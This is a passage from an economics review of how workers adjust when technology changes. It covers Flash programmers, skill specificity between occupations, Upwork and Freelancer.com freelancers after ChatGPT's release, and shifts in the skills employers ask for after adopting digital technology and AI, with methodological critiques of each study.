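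In the survey, more than 60% of programmers said that learning new skills had been an important way of adjusting, while about 35% said the same of using their existing skills. They learned mainly on paid projects and from online forums, and rated classroom courses least important. About 65% had switched mostly or entirely to other technologies.

Respondents said they cut their price by 40% on average to get a first project in a new skill, so a programmer who normally charged $20 an hour would ask for $12. Horton and Tambe see this discount as a payment for learning, but a beginner also works more slowly, so clients might pay less anyway. *Paying to Program?* (Tambe, Ye and Cappelli, 2020) also concludes that IT workers, especially younger ones, accept lower pay for the chance to learn new systems. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, puts that discount at only 2% to 4%. This figure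 and the 40% measure different things, because an employee who joins a firm with newer systems usually has useful skills already.

Programmers' average pay held up even though they earned 40% less when they worked with new skills. This may be partly because most of their work was never in Flash, so only some of their hours had to move to an unfamiliar technology. The pay cut also applied only to early projects.

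### Large markets for related skills

Flash programmers could move into other kinds of work on the site without lowering anyone else's pay much, because there were fewer than 2,000 of them and more than 250,000 people had applied for work there by the time of the letter. In the model, too, the market for other skills is so large that newcomers do not affect it.

Much of the Flash programmers' experience was also useful in other work. Horton and Tambe estimated that Flash experience raised a programmer's pay for other work by about two-thirds as much as the same amount of non-Flash experience. They take this gap as evidence that Flash skills were partly specific to Flash, but it is small relative to the margin of error, so the skills may have been more transferable than they estimated.

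Freelancing made switching easier. A client who hires someone for a two-week project risks little by choosing a beginner, but a firm filling a permanent post may insist on experience. Horton and Tambe mention that workers who aren't used to short contracts and frequent changes of technology might adjust less easily.

The marketplace seems to reflect the wider demand for programming skills. Horton and Tambe tested this with FBML, a short-lived language for building Facebook applications. The number of FBML openings on the site rose and fell with Google searches for the language and with questions about it on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. This supports using the site to measure demand, but it does not show that salaried programmers switched skills as easily as freelancers.

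### When the growing jobs need different skills

Moving from Flash to HTML5 is a change of tools within one occupation. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) studied moves between occupations, which are larger. They use "skill specificity" to mean how much a worker's productivity changes when they move from one kind of work to another. When skill specificity is high, experienced workers cannot easily take the new jobs, even if those jobs pay more.

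They compared two periods in American history. After 1900, electricity and assembly lines raised demand for manufacturing jobs. After 1980, information and communications technology raised demand for occupations common in industries that used it heavily, including scientists, instructors and managers. Using census records for men aged 16 to 64, they estimated how employment grew in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to the new technology.

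| Outcome | Manufacturing, 1900–1940 | Information technology, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra employment growth over the period | About 20% | About 10% |
| When employment began to grow faster | By 1920 | After 2000 |
| Response of workers aged 30 to 64 | Clear growth | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Response of workers under 30 compared with older workers | 21% larger | 124% larger |

The article's text lists the first row as 0.2% and 0.1%, but the estimates are changes in logarithms of about 0.2 and 0.1, or roughly 20% and 10%.

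Pay in the occupations exposed to information technology rose quickly in the 1980s, yet older workers did not move into them. The rise in pay makes it unlikely that demand was slow to grow. Adão and colleagues think these occupations needed skills that few existing workers had.

To test this, they described each occupation by the importance of manual, routine and cognitive tasks. If x and z are the shares of each type of task in two occupations, the distance between them is

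D = Σ x·log(x/z)

An occupation that is 20% manual, 20% routine and 60% cognitive work is very close to one that is 30% manual, 20% routine and 50% cognitive, at a distance of about 0.03. It is much further, about 0.40, from one that is 50% manual, 30% routine and 20% cognitive. Occupations that used information technology heavily were further from the rest of the economy than manufacturing occupations had been in 1900.

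Within the later period, the effect of exposure also depended on how far an occupation was from the others. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised employment by about 12% in an occupation at an average distance. In an occupation one standard deviation further away, it raised employment by only about 5%, but pay rose more.

Their model separates two ways in which a generation of workers responds:

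Movement into the new work = η × (current pay advantage) + ψ × (lifetime pay advantage when the generation starts work)

The first term applies to everyone, and η is small when skills are specific. The second term applies only to people still choosing what to learn. Adão and colleagues reproduced the changes after 1980 by setting η to zero, so that no experienced worker moved and employment shifted only as new generations started work. People already working in 1980 could then expect to miss half of the eventual shift in employment. The model reproduced the faster changes after 1900 with a very large η.

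Adão and colleagues studied entry into growing occupations and did not follow workers whose own jobs had disappeared. They also had no descriptions of tasks from 1900, so they used later ones and assumed that occupations had kept roughly the same ranking. They don't claim to know how much of the difference between the periods comes from skill specificity. Their measure has only three types of task, so it would treat Flash and HTML5 programming as identical.

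Still, the comparison suggests that Flash is a favourable case because the programmers' new work needed many of the same skills. That would not be true for a loan officer who wanted to become a software engineer. In *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (2025), Adão and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. Workers may adapt quickly to language models they can use with their existing skills, but more slowly to AI systems that require specialised knowledge.

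### Shortages of old skills

Workers can also abandon an old technology before employers do. In *From Mainframes to Machine Learning*, Agrawal, Kim and Tambe (2026) used job advertisements and résumés to compare the skills firms ask for with those workers have. The gap between the two follows a U shape. It is large when a technology is new, shrinks as people learn it, and grows again when the technology is old but firms still depend on it.

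Slides for an earlier draft, *Skill Mismatch Over The Technology Lifecycle* (2025), explain the measurement. A language model scores a firm's advertisements and its workers' résumés from 0 to 1 in 25 skill categories. The gap between them is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their scores. If advertisements score 0.8 for data analysis and 0.5 for management, and résumés score 0.5 and 0.1, the gap across those two categories is 0.5. Because firms advertise for skills they lack, a gap does not prove that suitable people are hard to find.

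The later rise in the gap fits Horton and Tambe's account. If young programmers leave a declining technology and newcomers avoid it, the remaining employers have fewer and older people to choose from. Horton and Tambe (2025) conclude that firms cannot escape a shortage of programmers by choosing older technology. They suggest that older workers may suit this work well because they lose less by spending time on a skill with no future. MIT IDE cites COBOL, a much older programming language, as a case where people with a declining skill have earned relatively high pay for years.

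Agrawal and colleagues also found shortages of managerial and coordination skills. These shortages help explain why some firms with limited growth prospects keep old systems. A programmer who learns a firm's new software may therefore still lack the other skills the firm needs to switch systems.

An old skill stays well paid only if employers have no cheaper way to get the work done. A firm with Flash pages to maintain needed someone who knew Flash, so it had to keep paying well as programmers left. If software could have done the same work for the equivalent of $5 an hour, no employer would have paid a person $20 for it, however few Flash programmers remained. Workers who lose tasks to automation can still protect their income by moving to other work, but their leaving will not keep pay high for the old work.

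Automation may also affect the skills that displaced workers would normally turn to. Flash programmers could move to HTML5, PHP or Java because Apple's decision had not reduced demand for those skills. A model that writes code can work in all three. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) report that in online work more exposed to AI, clients now give less weight to workers' skills and experience and more to price.

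## Freelancers after the release of ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, clients of freelance websites could use it as a cheap substitute for some of the writing, translation and programming they bought. Demand for the work ChatGPT could most easily do fell within months. Some freelancers moved into programming, even though ChatGPT could write code too, and they seem to have lost less than those who stayed in their old fields.

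### Why platforms show substitution early

Clients on freelance platforms buy work one task at a time. On Upwork, one of the largest, a client posts a job, freelancers apply, and the client hires one of them, often for a short project. If ChatGPT can write the next product description, the client doesn't post the job. To replace a staff writer with ChatGPT, an employer would have to end a contract and find someone else to do the writer's other tasks.

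Platforms also record which jobs each freelancer bids on, so researchers can see when people seek work in a new field before anyone hires them, as Horton and Tambe did with Flash programmers. Bids are informative because freelancers have to ration them. On Freelancer.com, another large platform, workers can submit only a limited number of bids a month unless they pay for more, according to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025). The site also uses past reviews to rank the bids shown to clients, which helps established freelancers.

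### Where demand fell and where it grew

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected occupations, and earned 5.2% less. The figures for designers and artists after the release of image generators in 2022 were almost the same.

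The true fall in jobs was probably larger. Most freelancers have months without a new job, so Hui and colleagues used a substitute for the logarithm that can handle zeros, but its estimates are not true percentages when zeros are common. In their more detailed results, the chance of getting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and writers who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs, which together suggest a drop of about 14%.

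In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the same three economists write that experienced, highly rated freelancers lost more than others. In their paper, they call this evidence only "suggestive", because many of the estimates, especially those for income, are indistinguishable from zero. The evidence is firmer that a good record gave no protection. One possible reason is that the best freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices much when a cheap substitute appeared.

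*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Image generators reduced posts for image work by 17%. The writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and better paid, so the simplest jobs seem to have been the first that clients stopped posting.

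Some fields grew at the same time. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than three million job posts into 116 groups by the skills they required. The study used a language model to help label 12 groups as replaceable by AI, 59 as complementary to it and 45 as unaffected. The table shows how posts changed relative to the unaffected groups.

| Type of work | Change in job posts |
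|---|---|
| "About us" pages for websites | −59% |
| Writing for estate agents | −52% |
| Translation between Western European languages | −23% |
| All replaceable skills | −25% |
| All complementary skills | No clear change |
| Machine learning | +24% |
| AI chatbots | +179% |

Total demand on the platform rose, but this did little to help most displaced writers, because the fastest-growing jobs required specialised technical skills and clients posted fewer jobs for novices in the complementary fields. The losses in replaceable work were concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks.

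The early studies disagree about programming. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that translators lost work and earnings after ChatGPT's release while web developers gained both. They explain the difference with an inflection point, before which better AI helps workers in a field mainly by making them more productive, and after which it hurts them because it can do enough of the work itself. Demirci and colleagues found that posts for coding jobs had fallen along with posts for writing jobs. The studies group jobs differently, and their data end in 2023, when AI could do much less programming on its own than it can now.

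### Who stayed and who moved

Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2026), in *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, studied freelancers who were already active when ChatGPT was released. They compared freelancers in fields more and less exposed to AI, and those with higher and lower skill levels. They looked at whether freelancers kept bidding, whether they changed fields and whether they bid for more valuable contracts.

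Exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and directed more of their bids towards higher-value contracts. The most skilled freelancers were less likely than others to cut back their bidding, change fields or move to more valuable contracts.

Yiu and colleagues attribute this to what freelancers lose by starting again. A legal translator with ten years' experience gives up more by moving into marketing than someone who has done a few short jobs in several fields. Older Flash programmers stayed in Flash for the same reason. But Yiu and colleagues reported in slides presented in October 2024 that experienced and skilled freelancers were more likely than others to add AI-related words to their profiles while staying in their field. These words show how freelancers advertise themselves, but not necessarily what they have learned.

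According to the slides, the researchers measured changes of field in two ways. The first measure checked whether the specialisation that attracted most of a freelancer's bids was the same as in the previous three months. A freelancer who sends six bids for translation and four for editing, then four and six, would count as having a new main field, although little has changed. The second measure, cosine similarity, avoids this problem by comparing the whole distribution of bids on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sets of bids in this example score 0.92, whereas a translator who moved entirely to web design would score 0.

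An earlier version of the study covered 312,143 freelancers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, established freelancers submitted 51% to 62% fewer bids after ChatGPT's release, although total contracts and earnings on the platform held steady. AI may not explain the whole drop, because the comparison period in the slides, June 2021 to May 2022, accounts for seasonal patterns but not for other differences between the years, such as the pandemic boom in remote work.

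That version also reported that established freelancers in crowded fields, especially skilled ones, had shifted their bids away from contracts worth more than $1,000. This seems to contradict the published result, but both could be true if they use different comparisons. Suppose less exposed freelancers cut the share of their bids that go to expensive contracts from 30% to 20%, and exposed freelancers cut theirs from 30% to 25%. Both groups have moved towards cheaper work, but the exposed group has moved towards expensive contracts by 5 percentage points relative to the other.

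Freelancers can also appear to move upmarket without changing what they do. A translator who bids for every available job might bid for eight worth $100 and two worth $1,000, an average of $280. If half of the $100 jobs disappear, the average rises to $400. Since simple jobs disappeared faster, part of the move to higher-value contracts may reflect a change in the jobs clients offered.

### Moving into programming

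*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023; since revised) measured whether freelancers benefited from changing fields. It divided 1.6 million jobs from September 2021 to August 2023 into submarkets by the skills required. Job posts in exposed submarkets fell by about 20% relative to the others, but bids fell by only about 15%, so freelancers faced more competition for each job. The paper gives these falls as 22.1% and 16.8%, but those figures are changes in logarithms, which overstate percentage falls.

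Job posts fell by a similar amount in programming and in other exposed work, but bids fell less in programming. To find out whether freelancers were moving into programming, Liu and colleagues followed 132,260 who had bid both before and after ChatGPT's release. They calculated the share of programming skills among all the skills listed on the jobs each person bid for. The table shows how much more this share rose for freelancers whose earlier bids were all in exposed fields than for those with no earlier bids in these fields.

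| Freelancers | Extra rise in programming share |
|---|---|
| All | 2.3 points |
| With a perfect rating | 7.0 points |
| With a lower rating or none | 1.4 points |
| With earnings before ChatGPT | 10.8 points |
| With no earnings before ChatGPT | −0.7 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that high-skilled freelancers led the move, which seems to contradict Yiu and colleagues, but the two studies define skill differently. Three-quarters of the freelancers on Liu and colleagues' platform had no reviews, so their high-skilled group is made up of people who had already won work there. In their slides, Yiu and colleagues measured skill by the level that clients had asked for in a freelancer's past jobs. Both findings can hold if people who had not yet won work on the platform struggled to enter programming, while those with the most specialised work had good reason to stay where they were.

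Among freelancers who had earned money before ChatGPT, those who kept relying on exposed fields and did not move towards programming lost about a fifth of their monthly income from the platform, compared with freelancers in less exposed fields. Those who moved towards programming earned about 12% more per bid. Their total income was about 7% higher, but this difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

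So moving seems to have preserved income rather than raised it. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the freelancers who chose to move were more often highly rated and might have kept their income anyway. An early version of Yiu and colleagues' paper (2024) also reports that repositioning could reduce the losses.

### New skills or a different mix of workers

A platform's workforce can shift towards programming even if nobody learns to program. If a site has 50 translators and 50 programmers, and 20 translators leave, programmers' share rises from 50% to 62.5%.

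The figures for whole submarkets cannot rule this out. Liu and colleagues found no clear sign that newcomers explained the steady supply of bids in programming. They conclude that freelancers switching from other fields must explain it, but established programmers may also have sent more bids each once AI made their work faster.

Their data on individuals are more convincing because they compare each person's bids with the same person's earlier ones. The sample includes only 6.7% of the two million freelancers who bid during the period, but this group sent 60% of all bids. It therefore represents the platform's regular workers fairly well, but leaves out everyone who gave up after ChatGPT arrived. Hui and colleagues kept only freelancers who worked in a single occupation, so their data cannot show switching.

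Exit and adaptation can happen at once. Teutloff and colleagues describe research by Lysyakov and Viswanathan on a design platform threatened by image-generating AI, where the weaker designers left and the stronger ones took on more complex tasks. Both changes would have raised the average complexity of the remaining designers' work, but only the move to more complex tasks is adaptation.

Even a successful bid in a new field is weak evidence of a new skill, because a writer who wins a programming job may be using ChatGPT to write the code. Interviews give more direct evidence of learning. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026) describes freelancers who use AI to plan their studies and explore unfamiliar skills, but do not rely on it as their main teacher because they have to check its answers. They also have no credible way to show clients what they have learned.

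Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in 2025. Ten said that AI had forced them to change or update their skills. One had left graphic design, mainly because AI could now do the basic design tasks that used to pay well, and moved into academic writing, which ChatGPT can also do.

### When skilled workers become interchangeable

AI could make skilled labour more like a commodity if it improves weak workers' output more than strong workers'. Buyers of a commodity, such as wheat, treat sellers' products as equivalent and choose the cheapest. Suppose a client would pay $90 for an expert's article and $60 for a beginner's. If AI raises the value of the expert's article to $92 and the beginner's to $85, the premium for expertise falls from $30 to $7.

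Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for this effect among 49,610 Upwork freelancers, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. For each quarter, they fitted a statistical model to predict a freelancer's number of contracts based on their profile description, education and work history, record on the platform, and hourly rate. They then calculated how much each of these four factors contributed to the prediction.

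After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the three measures of skill and experience fell by 7.8% in translation, the most exposed field, relative to unexposed fields. The contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

The four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so when translators get fewer contracts, at least one contribution must fall, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. The 7.8% therefore does not mean that clients give experience 7.8% less weight. A translator's profile also identifies its owner as a translator, so falling demand for translation may appear in the model as a fall in the value of the profile. The rise in price's contribution is more informative because it went against the general decline.

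Stronger freelancers also seem to have lost some of their advantage in the most exposed field. The gap in demand between freelancers with strong and weak profiles narrowed by 6.2% more there than in unexposed fields, and by 10.3% more in the last year of data. The gap between freelancers with high and low hourly rates narrowed by 7.9% more in the last year, but its change over the whole period was too small to distinguish from zero.

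The result for strong profiles may be partly due to how Siddiq and Zhang measure demand, which is as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. Suppose all freelancers lose 20% of their work, so that a strong one drops from 4 contracts to 3.2 on average and a weak one from 0.5 to 0.4. On this measure, demand falls by 0.17 for the strong freelancer and 0.07 for the weak one, so the gap narrows even though both lost the same proportion of their work. This problem affects the comparison by hourly rate less, because the two groups' demand was closer to begin with. The recent shift towards cheaper freelancers is therefore the best evidence that clients now treat freelancers as interchangeable.

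Siddiq and Zhang cannot tell whether individual clients changed their preferences. If the clients who cared most about quality left the platform, those who remained would look more sensitive to price. The hourly rates also come from profiles as they stood in March 2026, so a freelancer who had recently cut their rate would count as cheap for the whole study period.

Hasan's interviews show how AI can lower the price of work that people still do. One freelancer in online marketing said clients justified lower offers by saying they could do the job with AI. The former graphic designer said people in his circle once refused to design a logo for less than $5 but now charged $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then AI and template websites.

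Upwork is more optimistic. It reports in *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* that freelancers doing AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour than others, and that AI is replacing only the lowest-value jobs. Upwork has an interest in saying so, and the pay comparison is between different people, so freelancers who do AI work may have been better paid before they started it.

### Three cents of AI for a dollar of labour

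*Payrolls to Prompts* estimates how much firms spend on AI when they cut spending on freelancers. Its author, Ryan Stevens, is a director at the business payments company Ramp and used its customers' spending records from 2021 to 2025. Despite its title, the study has no payroll data. It measures labour as spending on seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and AI as spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

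Stevens grouped firms by the share of their spending that went to these marketplaces just before ChatGPT's release. In the group that had relied on them most, each $1 cut from freelance spending came with $0.03 of extra AI spending. In the next group it was $0.30, and Stevens thinks the true figure probably lies between the two.

Even the lower figure is uncertain, because it does not match the paper's own estimate that AI costs 4–5% as much as the labour it replaces. In the group that had relied most on freelancers, AI's share of spending rose by 0.8 percentage points while the marketplaces' share fell by 15 points, a ratio of just over 5 cents to the dollar.

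A bigger problem is that some of the fall in freelance spending would probably have happened without AI. A firm that hired many freelancers to build a website in spring 2022 would have spent less on them later anyway, and such firms are likely to be in the group with the highest freelance spending. Stevens notes that this group spent a larger share on freelancers in late 2021 than in early 2022, so the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. If AI replaced less freelance work than the estimate assumes, firms spent more than 3 cents on AI for each dollar of freelance spending it replaced.

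The AI figure is also incomplete, because it leaves out other suppliers, such as Google and Microsoft, and the wages of staff who use the tools or check the results. But most of the AI spending it includes probably had nothing to do with freelancers. Across all the firms, OpenAI and Anthropic's share of spending rose from zero to 2.85%, while the marketplaces' share fell by only about half a percentage point, from 0.66% to 0.14%. The study supports the claim that firms that relied heavily on freelancers replaced some of them with AI at low cost, but it doesn't establish exactly how much AI spending replaces a given amount of spending on labour.

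### What platforms cannot show about salaried work

A freelance job is often a single task with a clear result. A salaried translator may also manage outside suppliers, advise colleagues and answer for mistakes, and an employer cannot stop paying for one of these tasks as easily as a client can stop posting jobs. Hui and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the effects they estimate would be as large in ordinary employment.

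In Liu and colleagues' data, 92% of freelancers came from developing economies. Many had never won a job on the platform, so their difficulties are weak evidence of how an experienced professional with a permanent post would fare. Platform records also can't show whether someone who stopped bidding found a salaried job, went back to education or became unemployed.

Teutloff and colleagues suggest that junior employees with AI can now do tasks their firms used to send to novice freelancers. If so, demand for freelancers may be falling because salaried staff have taken over some of their work.

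## The skills employers ask for after adopting digital technology

A displaced worker can move to a new skill only if employers will pay for it. Freelancers who turned to programming could bid for jobs immediately, but a salaried worker needs a firm with a vacancy. Job advertisements list the skills firms want, so researchers use them to see which skills become more or less in demand after firms adopt digital technology.

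### Chinese listed firms

Cheng (2025), in *Digital Transformation and the Restructuring of Employment*, studied companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2016 to 2023. Cheng measured digital transformation with a commercial index of how often and how prominently a firm mentions digital technology in its annual reports and other disclosures. Cheng then collected the firms' job advertisements from six recruitment websites and used a language model, with keyword rules as a back-up, to sort the job titles into five groups. This method sorted 492 of 500 checked titles correctly.

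The table shows how the mix of advertisements changes when a firm scores one point higher on the index, which is about one standard deviation.

| Group | Examples | Average share of advertisements | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Accountants, doctors, software engineers | 22.5% | +1.9 points |
| Technical | Technicians, web designers | 14.6% | +0.4 points |
| Managerial | Project managers, HR directors | 15.4% | No clear change |
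| Auxiliary | Clerks, receptionists | 10.1% | −0.5 points |
| Manual | Drivers, cleaners | 37.4% | −1.9 points |

The shift of 1.9 percentage points is modest, equal to about eight of the roughly 411 advertisements the average firm posted each year. According to Cheng's abstract, managerial hiring also rises, but the estimated increase is only 0.1 points and indistinguishable from zero.

The abstract also reports that demand for routine and manual tasks falls, but the estimates show it rising. When the index is one point higher, the score is about 56% higher for abstract tasks, 40% higher for manual tasks and 28% higher for routine tasks. These scores depend on the number of advertisements, not their shares, so they all rise if a firm advertises more jobs of every kind. Such an increase in advertising would be hard to reconcile with Cheng's statement that total hiring declines modestly with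 digital transformation.

The estimates do not show that digital technology caused the shift towards professionals. Cheng writes in the introduction that the study will compare each firm with itself over time, but the regressions compare different firms, adjusting for industry, province and year. A firm with many engineers may write more about digital technology and also advertise for more professionals, whatever it has recently adopted. Some firms may also write about technology they hardly use.

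Cheng used the average index of other firms in the same city as an instrumental variable, and the estimate for professionals rose to 7.9 points. But a city with many digital firms probably has more professionals to recruit, which would raise their share of job advertisements even at firms that had adopted no digital technology.

### Which tasks the model gives to machines

Cheng explains the results with a model in which tasks run from the simplest (z = 0) to the most complex (z = 1). Each task mixes three kinds of work:

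- Manual: m = 1 − z
- Routine: r = 4z(1 − z)
- Abstract: a = z

The firm gives each task to the cheapest option, either one of the five groups of workers or digital capital, such as software. A group's cost is its wage divided by its productivity, which is the sum of its abilities at each kind of work, weighted as above. The cost of digital capital is p/(κ + θz^γ), where p is its price, κ is its basic productivity, θ is the firm's digital capability and γ is greater than 1.

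The model requires the three weights to add up to 1, but they add up to 1 + 4z(1 − z), which is 2 for a task in the middle of the range. This error doubles workers' apparent productivity at these tasks, where routine work is most important, but doesn't affect that of digital capital, so routine work looks harder to automate than it is. Dividing each weight by 1 + 4z(1 − z) would correct the error, giving a middle task weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

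A larger problem remains after that correction, because the model as printed describes a technology that substitutes for high-skilled work. If κ is 1, γ is 2 and a firm's digital capability θ doubles from 1 to 2, the productivity of digital capital rises by 1% for a simple task (z = 0.1) and by 45% for a complex one (z = 0.9). Better technology therefore raises productivity most on the complex tasks that professionals do, and not at all on the simplest. Yet Cheng derives the opposite prediction, that manual and auxiliary workers lose tasks while professionals gain importance. The recruitment results match that prediction, so they do not support the printed model.

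### Big data pilot zones

Government policy allows a better comparison, because individual firms did not choose when it began. In February 2016 China approved its first national big data pilot zone, in Guizhou province, and in October it added seven more, including Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. The zones were meant to promote the use of big data in traditional industries.

Wang and Yang (2024), in *国家级大数据综合试验区的就业效应研究*, used difference-in-differences to compare listed firms inside and outside China's national big data pilot zones. They estimated that firms in the zones had about 5% more staff than they would otherwise have had, but did not divide staff by skill. The increase was clearest in labour-intensive industries and indistinguishable from zero in technology-intensive ones, though the gap between the two is within the margin of error. Wang and Yang suggest that technology firms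 were already using big data before the policy.

*国家级大数据综合试验区设立与就业增长* (Shen, Qiao and Tan, 2024) used data on listed firms from 2010 to 2021 and found that national big data pilot zones raised employment among workers of all education levels, in both high- and low-status occupations. The growth came partly from new kinds of jobs, and partly from larger markets and easier access to finance. A firm that can borrow more may hire both graduates and labourers, so these gains do not show that big data itself made high-skilled workers more useful.

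Hao and Zhang (2025), in *公共数据开放政策的就业效应研究*, found that when Chinese authorities opened public data to outside users, listed firms employed more high-skilled and low-skilled workers but fewer middle-skilled workers. Pay gaps within firms also widened.

Zhang, Situ and Li (2025), in *企业数字化转型、城市数字基础设施与劳动力数字技能需求*, looked at skills more directly. They used a language model to build a vocabulary of digital skills from the tasks of digital occupations in China's official classification, then searched for those skills in Chinese listed firms' job descriptions. Firms that went further in digital transformation asked for more digital skills. Demand at these firms therefore seems to have moved towards skills that a displaced worker might learn, although none of these studies shows who filled the jobs.

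### How a skill loses importance

The Chinese studies mostly compare kinds of worker. But the skills an employer wants can also change within a job whose title stays the same. Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills*, measure a skill's importance in a role as its share of everything the role requires:

R = s / S

Here s is the requirement for the skill and S is the total requirement for all skills. For advertisements, both are counts of the skills listed. Suppose an advertisement for an office manager lists 20 skills, and two of them, negotiation and presentation, are social. The table shows three ways AI could reduce the share of skills that are social.

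| Change | What happens in the job | Social skills listed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | The manager negotiates with suppliers | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| Deskilling | AI suggests what to say, so a weak negotiator can do the task | 1 of 19 | 5.3% |
| Skill displacement | AI orders supplies itself, so the task disappears | 1 of 19 | 5.3% |
| Reweighting | The manager still negotiates, but also prepares budgets and checks contracts | 2 of 25 | 8% |

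After reweighting, a good negotiator is as useful as before, but the job also requires other skills. Deskilling and displacement both make negotiation less valuable, and a reader cannot tell them apart from a job advertisement because the word "negotiation" disappears in both cases. Each process can also run in reverse. For example, if AI took over an office manager's bookkeeping, social skills would make up a larger share of the job without becoming more necessary.

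Many forecasters expect that AI will often take over analysis and leave people to work with one another. Gulati and colleagues tested this idea on nearly seven million job advertisements that 595 American public companies posted from 2022 to 2024. They compared changes after ChatGPT's release between roles for which at least one firm later mentioned generative AI in an advertisement and roles for which none did. These roles are narrower than official occupations. For example, "software engineer" and "solutions architect" are separate roles within one occupation.

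Social skills' share of the skills listed rose by 0.11 percentage points less in roles that used AI than in other roles, a difference equal to 3.4% of the share's average of about 3.3%. Employers asked for about as many social skills as before and added other skills, mainly in finance, human resources and law.

The share of cognitive skills, such as problem solving and critical thinking, did not clearly change. Gulati and colleagues say that demand for them "held steady", but the margin of error includes a fall of nearly 10%, so cognitive skills could have fallen more than social ones. Cheng cites an earlier version of the study, which reached a different result, as evidence that generative AI raised requirements for both cognitive and social skills.

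Gulati and colleagues think employees now use AI to do administrative work themselves instead of asking specialists. If so, a marketing assistant who checks a contract with AI has a broader job and leaves less work for the legal department. They point out that the added skills appeared mainly outside finance, human resources and legal jobs, and mainly among non-managers. But the estimate for jobs inside those departments was nearly two-thirds as large as the estimate for jobs outside them, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

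The way the study identifies AI roles may also produce some of the reweighting. A role whose advertisements became longer after 2022 was more likely to mention an AI tool at least once and to list extra skills of other kinds. Gulati and colleagues found similar results after removing the names of AI tools from their counts, but that does not correct for the overall length of the advertisements.

### Skills that firms stop asking for

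Managers and many other professionals spend much of their time organising other people's work. Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) asked in *Skill Deprioritization* whether firms began to look for fewer people with these organising skills once ChatGPT was available.

One model treats a manager's work as a queue of problems. Suppose a manager receives four problems a day and can solve five. In a simple queue with random arrivals, the average time from a problem's arrival to its solution is 1/(5 − 4), or one day. If AI lets the manager solve six a day, the firm can send the manager five a day with the same delay. The manager can then supervise about a quarter more people, so the firm needs fewer managers.

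Devigili and colleagues expected the effect to appear first in work that AI can speed up directly, such as breaking projects into tasks, passing on information and monitoring performance. They expected later changes, if any, in choosing people for tasks, designing incentives and settling conflicts. To test this, they followed 1,820 listed American firms from a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after it. The table shows how the number of job advertisements listing each skill changed at firms in industries more exposed to language models, relative to firms in less exposed industries.

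| Organising skill | Change in advertisements | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing work into tasks | −23% | Yes |
| Monitoring performance | −23% | Yes |
| Written communication, such as reports | −22% | Yes |
| Coordination | −21% | Yes |
| Solving operational problems | −19% | Yes |
| Live communication, such as meetings | −18% | Yes |
| Resolving conflicts | −20% | No |
| Designing incentives | −14% | No |
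| Matching people and resources to tasks | −8% | No |
| Staffing | +20% | No |

Devigili and colleagues read their results as closely matching their predictions, and describe demand for conflict resolution as more stable than demand for the skills that declined. But the estimated fall for conflict resolution, 20%, is about as large as the falls for those skills, though less precise. The data therefore do not show that firms kept asking for people who can resolve conflicts while asking less for people who can run meetings.

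These figures also count advertisements, so they fall whenever a firm recruits less. If 40% of a company's advertisements ask for planning skills and it cuts its advertisements from 100 to 80, the number asking for planning falls by 20%, from 40 to 32, although the company values planning as much as before. When Devigili and colleagues adjusted for each firm's total demand, they still found declines in coordination and task division, the only two skills they name. The falls in monitoring and communication may be largely due to weaker recruitment.

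The timing is another reason for caution. Advertisements for people who can divide work into tasks fell by 23% in the three months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised around it. Devigili and colleagues interpret the early changes as a response to what managers expected AI to do. The decline in demand for monitoring skills grew from 15% to 25% after the release of GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. This supports a real effect, but the decline in demand for task division did not grow after that release.

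Both American studies are evidence against the common advice that displaced professionals should rely on their social skills. The stock analysts and the loan officers in Zhejiang used personal contact to bring in business or information from outside the firm. But firms now seem to want less coordination, much of which takes place between colleagues, and AI can reduce the need for it by giving each colleague the information directly.

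### The distance between skills

If employers want new skills, workers may find some much harder to learn than others. Counting the skills that appear in or disappear from job advertisements does not show this difference, because a new programming language counts the same for a programmer who already knows one as for a factory worker who knows none.

In *Low-Skilled Occupations Face the Highest Upskilling Pressure*, Tong, Wu and Evans (2021) mapped 15,182 skills from 167 million American job advertisements posted between 2010 and 2018. They used word2vec, a program designed to learn which words have related meanings from the words that appear near them. It placed each skill according to the other skills that employers listed with it, so two programming languages are close together and food preparation is far from both.

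An occupation's position is the average of the positions of its most commonly requested skills. If A is that position in 2010 and B is the position in 2018, the distance the occupation has moved is

d = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

This is 0 if the two positions lie in the same direction from the centre of the map, and 1 if they are at right angles, which means the skills are unrelated.

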